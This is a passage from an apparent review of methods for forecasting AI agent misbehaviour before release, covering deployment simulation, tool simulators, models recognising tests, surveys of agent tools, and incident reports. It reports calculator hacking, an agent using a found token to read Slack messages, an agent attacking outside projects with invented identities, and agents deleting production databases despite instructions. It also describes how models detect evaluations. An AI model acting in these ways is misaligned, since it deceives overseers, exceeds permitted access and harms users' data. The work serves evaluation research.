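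The previous model's rate is an accurate forecast when little has changed. The simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose real rate changed by at least 1.5×, but in only 3 of the other 9. A company that wants warning of large changes could therefore still find the simulation useful, though it would also get false alarms.

The second hypothesis was that the simulation would forecast rates better than Challenging Prompts. It did so in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers do not count this as confirmation because they corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the results. They also revised the simulation after GPT-5.4's release, so the new forecasts were not strictly made before release. They filed these forecasts on 20 April 2026, the day before anyone on the team looked at the production results, so they could not have fitted the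 forecasts to those results.

### Dividing the error between conversations and environment

A forecast may be wrong because people have different conversations with the new model, or because the simulated environment differs from production. Williams and colleagues separated the two causes by running GPT-5.4 again on prefixes from its own deployment. This gives r(5.4 → 5.4), which has the right conversations but still uses the simulated environment. The full error then splits into two ratios:

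r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

The first ratio on the right compares two sets of conversations in the same environment, so it measures input shift. The second compares simulation with production for the same deployment, so it measures the effect of the environment. Random variation affects both ratios, especially for the rarest misbehaviours. The two effects can also cancel. If the old conversations double the rate and the environment halves it, the forecast will be exactly right by luck.

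Differences between the evaluation and production environments were the main source of the largest forecast errors. If the evaluation environment had matched production perfectly, the worst error would have been about 2.5× instead of 21×.

This is weaker evidence for the strong claim than it first appears, because Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was their sampling pipeline, the software that sends a conversation to the model and collects its reply, which differed from the one in production. Such a difference could affect what the model reads or how it generates text without changing any tool, and some of those effects would count as input shift under the definitions used here. They did not measure the pipeline's effect separately from that of the tools.

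The method also keeps input shift small because its prefixes are real conversations with the previous model in the same product, usually a few months old at most. Prompts that evaluators write themselves may be much further from production. The researchers tested a larger shift with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with much older models. The average error rose from 1.75× with recent OpenAI conversations to 2.44×, which is noticeably worse but still far smaller than the 21× error.

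Rates of misbehaviour also varied from week to week while the same model was in use. In the median category, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, but in the categories that varied most, it was smaller. Changes in the conversations could explain some of the weekly variation, but OpenAI also updated the instructions it gives the models during those weeks, which may have contributed.

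The study has three of the four cells in the 2×2 design described earlier. It lacks the one in which GPT-5.4 answers the old conversations in the real production environment. Without that cell, we can't tell whether the environment distorts old conversations as much as new ones, and the calculation attributes any interaction between the environment and the age of the conversations to the environment.

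The decomposition therefore supports only the narrower claim that the environment causes the worst remaining errors once a test uses recent production conversations, but the environment includes more than the actions available to the model.

### Calculator hacking

The 21× error concerned a behaviour called calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched the web. OpenAI classifies this as reward hacking, meaning that a model learns to earn a good score in training without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1.

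The forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 would mean about 12 cases in 700,000 replies, while the real rate of 35.2 would mean about 246. The forecast was for a large fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the real rate more than tripled. The difference in conversations accounts for a factor of at most about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8.

The forecast rate of browser misuse was above zero, so unless the grader mislabelled every case, GPT-5.4 was able to use the browser in the simulation at least some of the time. In that case, a browser missing throughout can't explain the mismatch with production. The browser might have behaved differently in the simulation, which would make it an altered action, or the cause might lie elsewhere in the sampling pipeline. Researchers could find out by rerunning the same conversations and changing only the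 browser.

Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the method can find new problems. Williams and colleagues report that an automated audit of GPT-5.1's simulated deployment would have found it before release, although they ran the audit in retrospect. Their third hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in more than about 0.003% of replies, and the audit of its production traffic found none. That threshold assumes that the audit catches every behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample, but they could check its sensitivity only on calculator hacking.

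The researchers have since fixed the difference in sampling pipelines, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports some results from the revised simulation. When GPT-5.5 answered prefixes from its own deployment, the median error was 1.2× for harmful content and 1.5× for misaligned behaviour. Random variation could explain most of the errors for harmful content but not several of those for misaligned behaviour. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that release, produced no calculator hacking. The earlier simulation had missed this behaviour, so the result is reassuring only if the changes also fixed the cause of that miss.

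The revision changed the simulation so much that OpenAI could no longer fairly compare its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 with the real rates. The forecasts for that release therefore went unchecked, even though the method's main attraction is that anyone with the production data can check them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one. This removes errors that affect both models equally, but not those that affect only one, such as a fault in a tool that the new model uses more often.

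### Inventing a tool's reply

Replaying a chat is fairly easy because the model needs little besides the text. A coding agent, however, may make hundreds of tool calls in one turn, and the results depend on files, servers and other people's work, all of which have changed since the original conversation. Restoring all of these to their original state is often impossible. Connecting the untested model to the live systems would be dangerous because it could delete data or leak secrets.

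Williams and colleagues used a tool simulator instead, with another language model writing the replies. They tested this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI's own employees, choosing only sessions for which they had a full copy of the code, and gave the simulator four aids:

- The record of the original session, so that it can repeat a real result when the new agent issues the same command. This also reproduces failures such as a lost connection.
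- A copy of the code as it was at the time, in a container where the simulator can run commands that don't need the network.
- A searchable database of tool calls and replies from other sessions, which shows what a particular tool's output usually looks like.
- Read-only access to network services, so that it can look up what a request would have returned.

To measure realism, the researchers gave another model the start of a session and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked it to identify the real one. Without the aids, the model chose the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid they tested raised this rate on its own, and combining them raised it further.

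The judge's failure to tell simulated sessions from real ones does not guarantee that the simulated replies were correct. The researchers refined the simulator's instructions over eight rounds against the same kind of judge, and although they improved the judge too, a more capable one might have noticed more. GPT-5.4's rate of misbehavior is a better check. It was about the same with the simulator as in the real sessions, though the difference was only just within the margin of error. In the two later system cards, the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, mistook simulated sessions for real ones 42% and 42.6% of the time.

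The aids are least helpful when an agent does something new. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the original session is less useful when the new model takes a substantially different path. The database can't contain a reply to a command that no earlier agent could issue, and read-only access can't show what happens after a write. If the shop's coding agent used the hosting credential to delete the backups, an evaluator would still see the attempt, but the simulator would have to guess the hosting provider's reply. It might report success where the real provider would have asked for a second confirmation, or the reverse.

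OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation that replayed 54,218 internal Codex tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. An automated monitor flagged actions that a reasonable user would probably not have expected and would strongly object to. It flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times, a difference too large to be chance. But Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials. In one task, the user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret token in the settings of a running service and used it to read Slack messages as that service.

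Sharkey and colleagues would call reading those messages a reachable capability, since Astra first had to find the token. A sandbox with only the tools the user had in mind would not have revealed it. But OpenAI could include only tasks whose files and conversation it could recover. Tasks that depend heavily on outside systems are probably harder to recover, and an agent is likely to have its most consequential powers in those tasks.

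A simulator can also offer an action that nobody would allow in a live test. The same system card describes an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which Astra attempted difficult cybersecurity exercises that seemed to have internet access by accident. Language models simulated every tool, and no real network was reachable. In the simulation, Astra sometimes attacked open-source software projects outside the exercise, including by inventing identities to deceive their developers. It acted out of scope in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The available actions were the same in both sets of runs, so this is another case where changing the input prevented most of the harm.

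### Whether a model can tell that it is in a test

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable different tests are. GPT-5.2 generated the sessions, and a separate copy of it classified each one as real use or an evaluation. Other monitors searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for any reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee it.

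| Source of session | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

In each of the study's traditional tests, the copy recognised between 98.9% and 100% of sessions as tests. It read the whole session and was asked directly, so these rates show that the sessions contained clues, but they don't show whether the model noticed them while working. The last two columns come closer to measuring what the model noticed, though they leave out anything it didn't write down.

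The experiment didn't vary the tools, so it doesn't show whether a richer set would make a test less recognisable. The copy's reasoning suggests that it relied mainly on format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. The coding tests were almost always recognisable even though they gave the agent tools. An agent that can edit files but can't reach any network or colleague might find this suspicious too, but adding the missing tools while keeping the exam-style question would probably do little to make the test less recognisable.

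Faithful simulated tools may even make models suspect a test. A reader of the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* asked in a comment what makes models mention being tested. The reply listed tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that someone has edited since the model last read it, and said that these have the same effect in real and simulated sessions. If so, a test that copies production's unreliable services will also copy some of the suspicion they cause.

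The close match between simulation and production in the table comes from ChatGPT conversations. The match was weaker for Codex tasks with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning mentioned being in a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. Several models produced the original sessions, so differences between models may explain part of the gap. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

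In the UK AI Security Institute's exercises, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly pointed out inaccuracies in the simulation. The institute does not yet know whether this affected its behavior. A model will look safer than it is if it behaves well because it suspects a test, and more dangerous than it is if it attacks a target only because it believes the target is fake.

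### Old conversations and new powers

Deployment simulation depends on users' conversations with an earlier model. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) studied what happens when those conversations are old. They had newer models answer prefixes from WildChat, whose conversations are mostly short and rarely involve an agent doing a task. For six kinds of misbehaviour that they associate with agents, including lying about tools and calculator hacking, forecast errors were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. That figure is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6× they report for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. But in a separate statistical test, the forecasts were also significantly worse for the agent-related categories.

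Old conversations can still reveal some new failures. GPT-5.1 did calculator hacking about as often on WildChat prefixes as in its real deployment, although people wrote those messages at least a year before its release. An ordinary old request can prompt a model to misuse a new tool because the environment, not the prefix, supplies the tools. The shop could replay last month's requests with a simulated hosting credential available and check whether the agent uses the credential to repair a migration.

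The replay would not include requests that staff make only because they know about the new power, such as deleting old backups to free up storage. The agent might be most likely to delete the wrong backup when carrying out a request like that.

Rare failures are a related problem, because OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the risky conversations and then correcting for the bias, which is a form of importance weighting. They say even this would not be enough if new affordances create risks that old prefixes don't sufficiently elicit. Their results come from successive versions of similar models, and they warn against reading them as evidence of "robustness to any step-changes in model affordances".

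## Surveys of the tools deployed agents have and the tools benchmarks provide

Deployment simulation works least well when a new agent can take actions that its predecessor couldn't, so it matters how often deployed agents can do things that their tests left out. Researchers could measure this directly by comparing the actions available to each agent in production with those available in its tests. Instead, they have surveyed deployed agents and tests separately, and mostly for different agents.

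### A census of public agent tools

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) has the largest count on the production side, with 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. The tools came from 19,388 servers, small programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. Stein found the servers on GitHub and in a public registry, then used a language model to sort each tool into one of three classes.

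| Class | What the tool does | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Reads data, such as by searching the web | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | Analyses data or ideas, such as with a calculator | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | Changes something outside the agent, such as a file | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Human experts agreed with the model's label 81% of the time. Action tools' share of monthly downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months, and from 21% to 71% among servers published by registered companies. Most of the recent growth came from tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer.

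These figures count server downloads, whether or not an agent ever used the server. Stein had download counts for only 3,854 of the servers and treated each download as one use of every tool on the server. Suppose one server offers 20 browser commands, such as clicking and typing, and another offers two search tools. Downloading both adds 20 uses of action tools and two of perception tools, even if the agent only searches. Part of the rise to 65% may therefore come from popular browser servers splitting their commands into many separate tools.

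Stein also recorded each server's tools only once, in October 2025 for the older servers and in February 2026 for the rest. The trend therefore reflects changes in which servers people install, and can't show whether an existing server gained new capabilities after an agent was tested.

The census covers only public tools. Companies also write private ones, which may be more powerful, and Stein cautions that the downloads may mostly show what developers are trying out. A list of tools also doesn't show what an agent's credentials let it reach. Stein explains that ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated tool, through a browser with the user's login, or by running code with an access token. Only the first would appear in a list as a Google Drive tool. General-purpose tools such as browsers rose from 41% to 50% of downloads by the end of the period, so a list of tools is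 becoming a poorer guide to what an agent can do.

The action class is also broad, since it includes both editing a document and transferring cryptocurrency. To estimate the stakes, Stein matched tools to occupations and used a US survey in which workers rated the consequences of their decisions. Most action tools matched medium-stakes occupations such as systems administration. But a tool can be much more or less dangerous than the occupation it supports. In medicine, for example, Stein found tools for processing images but none for authorising prescriptions. Finance was an exception, with many tools for high-stakes work. The number of servers that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

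Stein did not record whether an action could be undone, but suggests doing so as an improvement. Experts at a NIST workshop on classifying agent tools proposed sorting them by risk and by what they can access, including whether they have write permission. Either approach would match the effect classes defined earlier more closely than a single class covering all actions.

### Benchmarks that match the task

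Most of what is known about benchmarks concerns their tasks. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) examined 43 benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks. They gave a language model the instructions for a sample of 10,288 tasks and asked it to match each task to occupations and skills in a US government database. The tasks clustered in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Management accounted for 1.4% of the matched examples and legal work for 0.3%, although people do most of the work in both fields on computers.

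The mismatch with the workforce is large, but the mismatch with the work that agents currently do may be smaller. Software and IT tools made up 67% of the tools in Stein's census. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use the company's models. A benchmark centred on programming could therefore represent today's agents fairly well but provide little information about the agents that companies are starting to use in finance or customer service.

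Neither comparison shows whether the benchmarks offer the right actions, because the model that did the matching read only the instructions. It would put "repair the failed migration" in the same category whether the agent had a disposable database or the hosting provider's credential. When Wang and colleagues measured task complexity, they deliberately avoided counting an agent's actions, since the count depends on which actions the environment offers. That makes sense for comparing work across benchmarks, but it leaves out information an evaluator would need to compare the available actions.

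The way some benchmarks were built may also hide the problem. *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a benchmark set in a simulated software company, points out that the makers of some earlier benchmarks wrote their tasks around the interfaces they already had. The tools in such a benchmark are likely to be enough for every task, so an agent has little reason to look for another credential, as it might in production when the obvious approach fails.

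*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes its 94 tasks from production work at seven companies, including screening job applicants, analysing investments and building mobile apps. The researchers spent about a month with each company, watched the work from end to end, and agreed with the company on a part that could stand alone as a test. One partner in clinical research first said it needed to convert Word documents to another format. The work turned out to involve four layers of reasoning, and in the resulting tasks the agent must calculate when patients should attend their visits.

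Taking a task out of its workflow preserves the vague instructions and scattered documents but removes many of the systems around them. An AlphaEval agent works in a container, where it receives files and produces a report, a program or a selection. In a typical procurement task, it chooses components from a spreadsheet of 2,000 to meet the requirements at the lowest cost. A deployed purchasing agent might also be able to place the order, and a test like this wouldn't measure whether it orders the wrong parts. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a sandbox can't easily reproduce the rich software environments in which production agents work.

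The results still give some support to the rival explanations. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Anthropic's Claude Code, scored 64.41 out of 100, so agents made many mistakes on production tasks even without the dangerous powers they could have in production. Some of these mistakes may come from differences in input, such as unstated requirements and information spread over several documents, and others may be ordinary errors. To separate these causes, the researchers would have had to run the same tasks with the requirements stated.

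The same model scored 53.45 in OpenAI's Codex, 11 points lower. The software around a model evidently matters a good deal, but the two products differ in their instructions as well as their tools, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of affordances alone.

### What developers disclose about their own tests

Developers may test their agents with more realistic tools than public benchmarks provide. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of this in public documents about 30 widely used agents, as of the end of 2025. They found system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release, for only four of the agents: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (A case study in the paper counts only two.) For many of the others, developers rely on documents about the underlying model, which may have been tested with quite different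 tools.

The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. These counts reflect what companies disclosed, since a company can test an agent thoroughly and publish nothing. Only four companies sent substantive comments when the researchers asked them to check their entries. Even a published result may not list the tools and permissions the agent had in the test, and without that list nobody outside the company can tell which of the deployed agent's actions were unavailable in the test.

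The index also shows why many developers couldn't test every action their agents might take in deployment. Twenty of the 30 agents accept tools through the Model Context Protocol, so a customer can connect a tool that didn't exist when the developer ran its tests. The 13 business platforms in the index also let customers build their own agents and choose what triggers them and which company records they can change. Staufer and colleagues observe that platform developers can't foresee every deployment, while customers have no way to inspect the model.

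It is doubtful whether customers then run their own tests. In a survey of 27 companies that sell AI products, Lu and colleagues found that about 70% left testing to developers as a side task, and about a quarter had no explicit criteria for judging their agents. The sample is small, but AI is these companies' main business.

### Production agents that can do less

Production can also allow an agent less than a benchmark does. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. They report that 68% of deployed agents run at most ten steps before a person intervenes. This figure is based on 60 answers about systems in production or pilot use, so sampling error alone leaves a range of about 56% to 80%. Research prototypes ran for considerably longer.

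The interviews are more informative about actions. Six teams allowed their agents only to read. One of these agents investigates faults in live services, then writes a bug report and proposes a plan, which engineers carry out. Three other teams kept their agents in sandboxed or simulated environments. Another team built its own software layer between the agent and the production tools. A benchmark with an unrestricted command line would give any of these agents many extra actions, and some of the failures it revealed could never happen in production.

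This is good evidence against assuming that agents always have more powers in production than in evaluations, though the limit on steps is weaker evidence than the restrictions on tools, since an agent can delete a backup in one step. Restrictions can also fail. One team gave its agent the same permissions as the user it was working for, but found that the agent could get around them when tools and documents had conflicting rules.

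Pan and colleagues also aimed to study successful deployments and recruited partly through their own professional networks, so a company that had lost a database after giving its agent too much access would have been less likely to take part. They caution against treating their figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The figures are also becoming outdated, as a later analysis by Anthropic found that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

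People may also loosen the restrictions as they get used to an agent. Claude Code asks for approval before each action by default. Anthropic reports that new users let it proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they hadn't simply stopped paying attention, although interrupting an agent can't prevent damage it has already done.

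Some deployments use configurations that neither a benchmark designer nor a careful company would choose. Developers sometimes run a coding agent in a loop that repeats the same prompt until the job is finished, often overnight and unattended. Others deploy a model without the search tool it had in testing, or without telling it the date. The model then can't check recent events, and may decide that a real request is fictional and take more risks with it. Search is an extra action here because only the test provided it, so extra actions can affect safety as well as task completion. Nobody seems to have measured how common these configurations are.

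Many of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed had no benchmark to compare with production. Fifteen of the 20 relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which different users receive different versions of the agent. Because an A/B test takes place in production, the agent has every action it would have in deployment, but it can also do real damage.

### How often agents do something irreversible

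Usage data can show what agents do with the tools they have. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from customers who build on its models and had Claude judge each one from the surrounding text. In this sample, 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

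Comparing the 0.8% with Stein's 65% suggests that most of what action tools do can be undone, although one figure counts installations and the other counts calls. For example, editing a file is an action, but a programmer can usually reverse it in seconds.

The 0.8% figure is less certain than the sample size implies. If Claude wrongly labelled 0.5% of the reversible calls as irreversible, those mistakes would make up more than half of the 0.8%. Any irreversible calls it labelled as reversible would make the figure too low. Claude also couldn't see the customer's wider systems, such as backups, which often determine whether an action can be undone.

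Anthropic also can't distinguish production from testing in these data, and believes that many of the riskiest calls were security evaluations. The sample might therefore include some of the tests that one would compare with production. Because the sample consists of individual calls, a long coding job with hundreds of small edits counts for much more than an agent that makes one bank transfer a day.

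Even if only a small share of calls are irreversible, a large share of jobs can include one. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about 8% of jobs with 10 calls would include at least one, as would about 33% of jobs with 50 calls. The true shares are probably lower, since irreversible calls are likely to cluster in certain jobs, such as answering customers' emails. Human involvement also seems to be lowest in the longest jobs. It appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex, and Anthropic regards these estimates as upper bounds because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

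All of these figures measure exposure, meaning how often an agent has a consequential action available or uses one. Harm also depends on how often the agent uses the action wrongly and how much damage results. The growth in payment servers means that more agents could send money to the wrong account, but the growth would look the same if none ever had. Emails to customers are irreversible, but most are probably the ones the company wanted to send. Identifying the harmful ones requires information about what happened afterwards, which is not in a list of tools or a single call.

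## Incident reports from staging and production systems

Unlike lists of tools and samples of calls, incident reports usually record what happened afterwards. Two of the best-documented failures happened years before AI agents existed. Their official accounts are detailed enough for us to work out what a staging system would have had to copy from production to give any warning.

### Knight Capital and GitLab

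Knight Capital was a US stockbroker whose software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. On 1 August 2012, in about 45 minutes, the software made trades that cost the company more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US markets regulator, explains how this happened. Knight accepted the SEC's order without admitting or denying its findings.

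Knight had stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005, it moved the part of Power Peg's code that counted how many shares had been traded, and didn't retest the function. Without the count, nothing stopped Power Peg from sending more orders once a customer's order was complete. In 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician mistakenly copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. On 1 August, the setting started the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth, which turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

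A staging system built to match Knight's plans would not have caught this, because in the plans all eight servers had the new code. To catch it, a staging system would have needed to copy the servers as they were after the release, receive orders with the reused setting switched on, and include a simulated exchange that reported trades back. The SEC suggests two simpler checks. A second technician could have compared the servers, and a retest in 2005 could have shown that the count no longer worked.

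The same staging system might also have helped with the repair. While the orders were still going out, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been deployed correctly. This made the problem worse, because Power Peg was still on those servers too.

Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million by using test data in production. In October 2011, it used test data in a weekend recovery exercise, and one trading desk mistakenly kept using the data to generate live quotes on Monday morning. Knight then added a check of the test data to its checklist for such exercises, but the SEC criticised this change for preventing only that exact problem.

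GitLab, which hosts programmers' code, accidentally deleted its main database on 31 January 2017. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), a spike in load had stopped a standby database from keeping up with the main one. To rebuild the standby, engineers had to empty its data directory and run a copying program, which produced no output. One engineer suspected that files left over from earlier attempts were blocking the program and tried to empty the standby's directory again, but ran the command on the main database. The engineer stopped the command after a second or two, but it had already deleted about 300 gigabytes.

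The program normally prints nothing while it waits for the main database to start sending data, but GitLab's instructions didn't mention this. A rehearsal in staging with two databases would probably have revealed it and removed the reason for the second deletion. It would have done less to prevent confusion between the servers, whose names differed only in the digits 1 and 2. GitLab's remedies included making it more obvious which machine an engineer is using.

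GitLab then discovered that its daily backups didn't exist. The backup program was for version 9.2 of the database software, but the database ran version 9.6, so every backup failed, and the mail system rejected the warnings. The software chose the right version only if it found a database on the same machine, and in production the backup ran on a different machine. Any attempt to restore a production backup would have exposed the problem. A test in staging might have missed it, because the backups would have worked if staging ran everything on one server.

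GitLab recovered most of its data from a copy of production that an engineer had loaded into staging for another purpose about six hours before the data loss. GitLab removes webhooks (automatic messages to other services) from its staging copies so that nobody triggers them by accident, so engineers had to restore them separately. Staging also used cheap, slow disks, and copying the data back took around 18 hours. These differences were sensible for testing but made staging a poor backup.

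Neither failure involved AI. A person with ordinary access can also delete the wrong database, so similar incidents with agents don't necessarily reveal a weakness specific to agents.

### Replit and PocketOS

In July 2025, an AI coding agent from Replit reportedly deleted a software company's live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Replit's chief executive responded to the incident. The deletion succeeded, so the agent evidently still had permission to change the database, and the freeze was only an instruction. Evaluators could test whether an agent obeys such an instruction without giving it access to a production system. They could announce a freeze in a sandbox with a disposable database, give the agent a reason to break the freeze, and check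 whether it changes the database.

PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, lost its production database in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in staging, it found that a credential didn't match and decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk, at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway.

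The agent looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent one command to Railway's API, the interface programs use to control the service, and the command deleted the production volume with no request for confirmation. PocketOS's instructions to the agent had forbidden destructive commands unless a user asked for them.

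Deleting the volume was a reachable capability in Sharkey and colleagues' sense. The case resembles the example of the shop's hosting credential, except that PocketOS had not meant to give the agent the token at all.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation is plausible, but it is weak evidence of what led to the command, because a model writes such explanations afterwards, with the record of its actions and the user's complaint in its context.

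Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He and Crane agree that the token gave full access but disagree about whether customers had a more limited option. Crane says that every Railway token was effectively unrestricted. Abdelwahab says that customers could already limit a token to one workspace or project, but he concedes that the token creation process didn't make this choice obvious.

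Abdelwahab also writes that a volume deleted in Railway's dashboard could be recovered for 48 hours, while deletion through the API took effect immediately. Anyone who had tested deletion in the dashboard would therefore have tested a safer action than the one the agent used. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the API now has the same 48-hour delay.

It was also unclear for a time whether the deletion was permanent. Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and Crane at first restored a copy that was three months old. But Railway also keeps separate off-site backups, and it recovered the data. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that this took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026). By then, PocketOS's customers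 had been without their recent bookings for at least a day. An evaluator would have needed to know about backups that the customer couldn't see to judge beforehand whether this deletion was reversible.

Some of the coverage gets basic facts wrong. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, writes that Anthropic operates Cursor, another company's product. 6abc dates the deletion to Saturday, but it happened on Friday. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, lists significant data loss and the deletion of all backups, although Railway's off-site backups survived.

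Little is public about what anyone had tested. Cooper's first reply to Crane included "We have evals for this." Abdelwahab describes evaluations of Railway's own agent, which works from a fixed set of tools and must submit deletions for a user to review. If Cooper meant those evaluations, they covered an agent with far less power than one holding an unrestricted token. PocketOS would then be a clear case of a missing action, but one sentence written within minutes of the news isn't enough to establish that.

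### A live database in place of a disposable one

Three months later, another agent destroyed a live database without having to look for a credential. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account, summarising the developer's Reddit post. The developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a personal website's database, hosted by Supabase. The agent had permission to run commands and to repair the database's layout and content by itself.

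The agent used Prisma, a program that manages changes to a database's layout. One Prisma command compares two versions of a layout using a "shadow" database that it can empty and rebuild. The agent gave the command the address of the live database as the shadow database. Prisma emptied all 22 tables and began to rebuild them from an outdated set of instructions, which lacked two of the tables. The site lost its user records, its reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools.

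The agent stopped within minutes and told the developer that it had destroyed the database and was to blame. The developer could recover most of the content from backups and other sources. Antipov reports that Anthropic had not replied, and attributes the accident partly to the agent's error and partly to the unrestricted access.

This is the incident most like the shop's failed migration. In an ordinary sandbox with a single disposable database, the same command would have done no harm, and an automatic grader might have given full marks if the final layout was correct. The evaluators would have needed two disposable databases rather than more tools, with one labelled as live so that the agent could confuse them. They would also have needed to check the live one afterwards. Such a test takes few resources and requires no dangerous permission.

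### Test environments connected to live files

In September 2026, a developer posted that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The developer has since deleted the post, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, so the surviving accounts are second-hand.

The agent was repairing software that analyses past prices of stock options. One of its tasks, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, was to rebuild a test environment. The environment contained junctions, links that look like folders but lead to files stored elsewhere. The deletion treated them as ordinary folders, so it followed them and deleted live files. It also damaged the project's version history beyond recovery, and the developer apparently had no copy on another machine. *Un agent IA Claude Code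 aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* traces the fault to a clean-up script the agent had written.

The agent needed no credential beyond the developer's own access to the disk. It was working in the right environment, but that environment wasn't separate from the live one. The junctions caused the damage, so running the script first in a container with a copy of the folders would have revealed the bug only if the copying program had kept the junctions as links instead of replacing them with ordinary folders.

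A test that gives an agent realistic powers can cause the same kind of loss. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that, in August 2026, an agent deleted a developer's real files during a test of safeguards against deletion. A clash between two variables apparently gave the command the wrong target. Anthropic's safety software had also switched the session to an older model, Opus 4.8, which may have contributed. In 2026, some tests also turned out to allow unintended access to outside systems.

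### Sorting the cases by cause

The table sorts six of these incidents by possible cause. "Mistaken environment" means that someone acted on one system thinking it was another, or thinking the action would affect only another. "Excess permission" means access that the job didn't require.

| Case | Missing action | Altered action | Input shift | Mistaken environment | Ordinary error | Excess permission |
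|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Likely | Likely | Possible | No | Yes | Yes |
| GitLab, 2017 | Unlikely | Possible | Possible | Yes | Yes | No |
| Replit, 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
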